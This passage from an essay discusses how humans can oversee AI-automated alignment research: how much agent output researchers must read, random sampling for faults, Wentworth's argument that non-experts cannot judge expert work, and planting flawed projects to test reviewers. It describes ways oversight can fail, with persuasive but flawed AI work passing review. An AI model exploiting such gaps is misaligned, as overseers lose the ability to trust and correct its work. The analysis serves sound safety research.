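Having people set the research agenda works only if they can keep up with the results. According to Infobae, by October the average OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, or about 40 a week. If each agent-workday took an hour to check, checking them all would take a 40-hour week.

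People therefore have to choose what to read. A random sample helps them find common faults. If 5% of projects share a bug, someone who reads 40 randomly chosen projects has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. But a random sample is unlikely to catch a single bad decision about the agenda. Agenda decisions are few and short enough to read in full, so people should read them first, then the surprising results they depend on.

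People will be under pressure to read less. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a situation in which AI labour greatly speeds up capabilities work while slow humans delay safety research. Developers would then have to hold back capabilities or let safety fall behind.

### The client who can't judge the work

John Wentworth, a critic of factored cognition, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that more reading time doesn't help people who can't recognise good work. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert can't explain why this is impossible, so the client concludes that it can be done. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in the client's position. Making the AI a better expert won't help them much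 if they don't know what to ask for.

The problem applies to conditioning too. Someone with poor taste can't reliably hire a good designer, because they can't tell which portfolio is good. Similarly, Wentworth argues that a non-expert can't reliably prompt a model to imitate an expert, because they can't tell a good imitation from a bad one. They may not notice the failure, so they can't rely on trial and error to fix it.

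A reviewer of the essay replied that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution, and open debate would hardly work. But the reviewer accepted that a reckless laboratory could ask its own AI for a plan and confidently follow bad advice.

Checking helps more with some kinds of research than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries most about evaluating research that nobody can test by experiment or check with formal methods. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, he suggests, more hopefully, automating the testable research first and using it to help automate the rest. The laboratory would then get better detectors fairly soon, but automating the choice of agenda would come late because that choice is among the hardest things to check.

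Wentworth advises the client to learn the subject, and he thinks that even partial understanding helps. The reviewers in the four-way test therefore need to be experts, and the laboratory has to measure how good they are. It could mix in 20 finished projects, each with a serious flaw that somebody else has planted. If the reviewers notice only six, their preference for the chain's projects may just mean that the chain's papers are persuasive.
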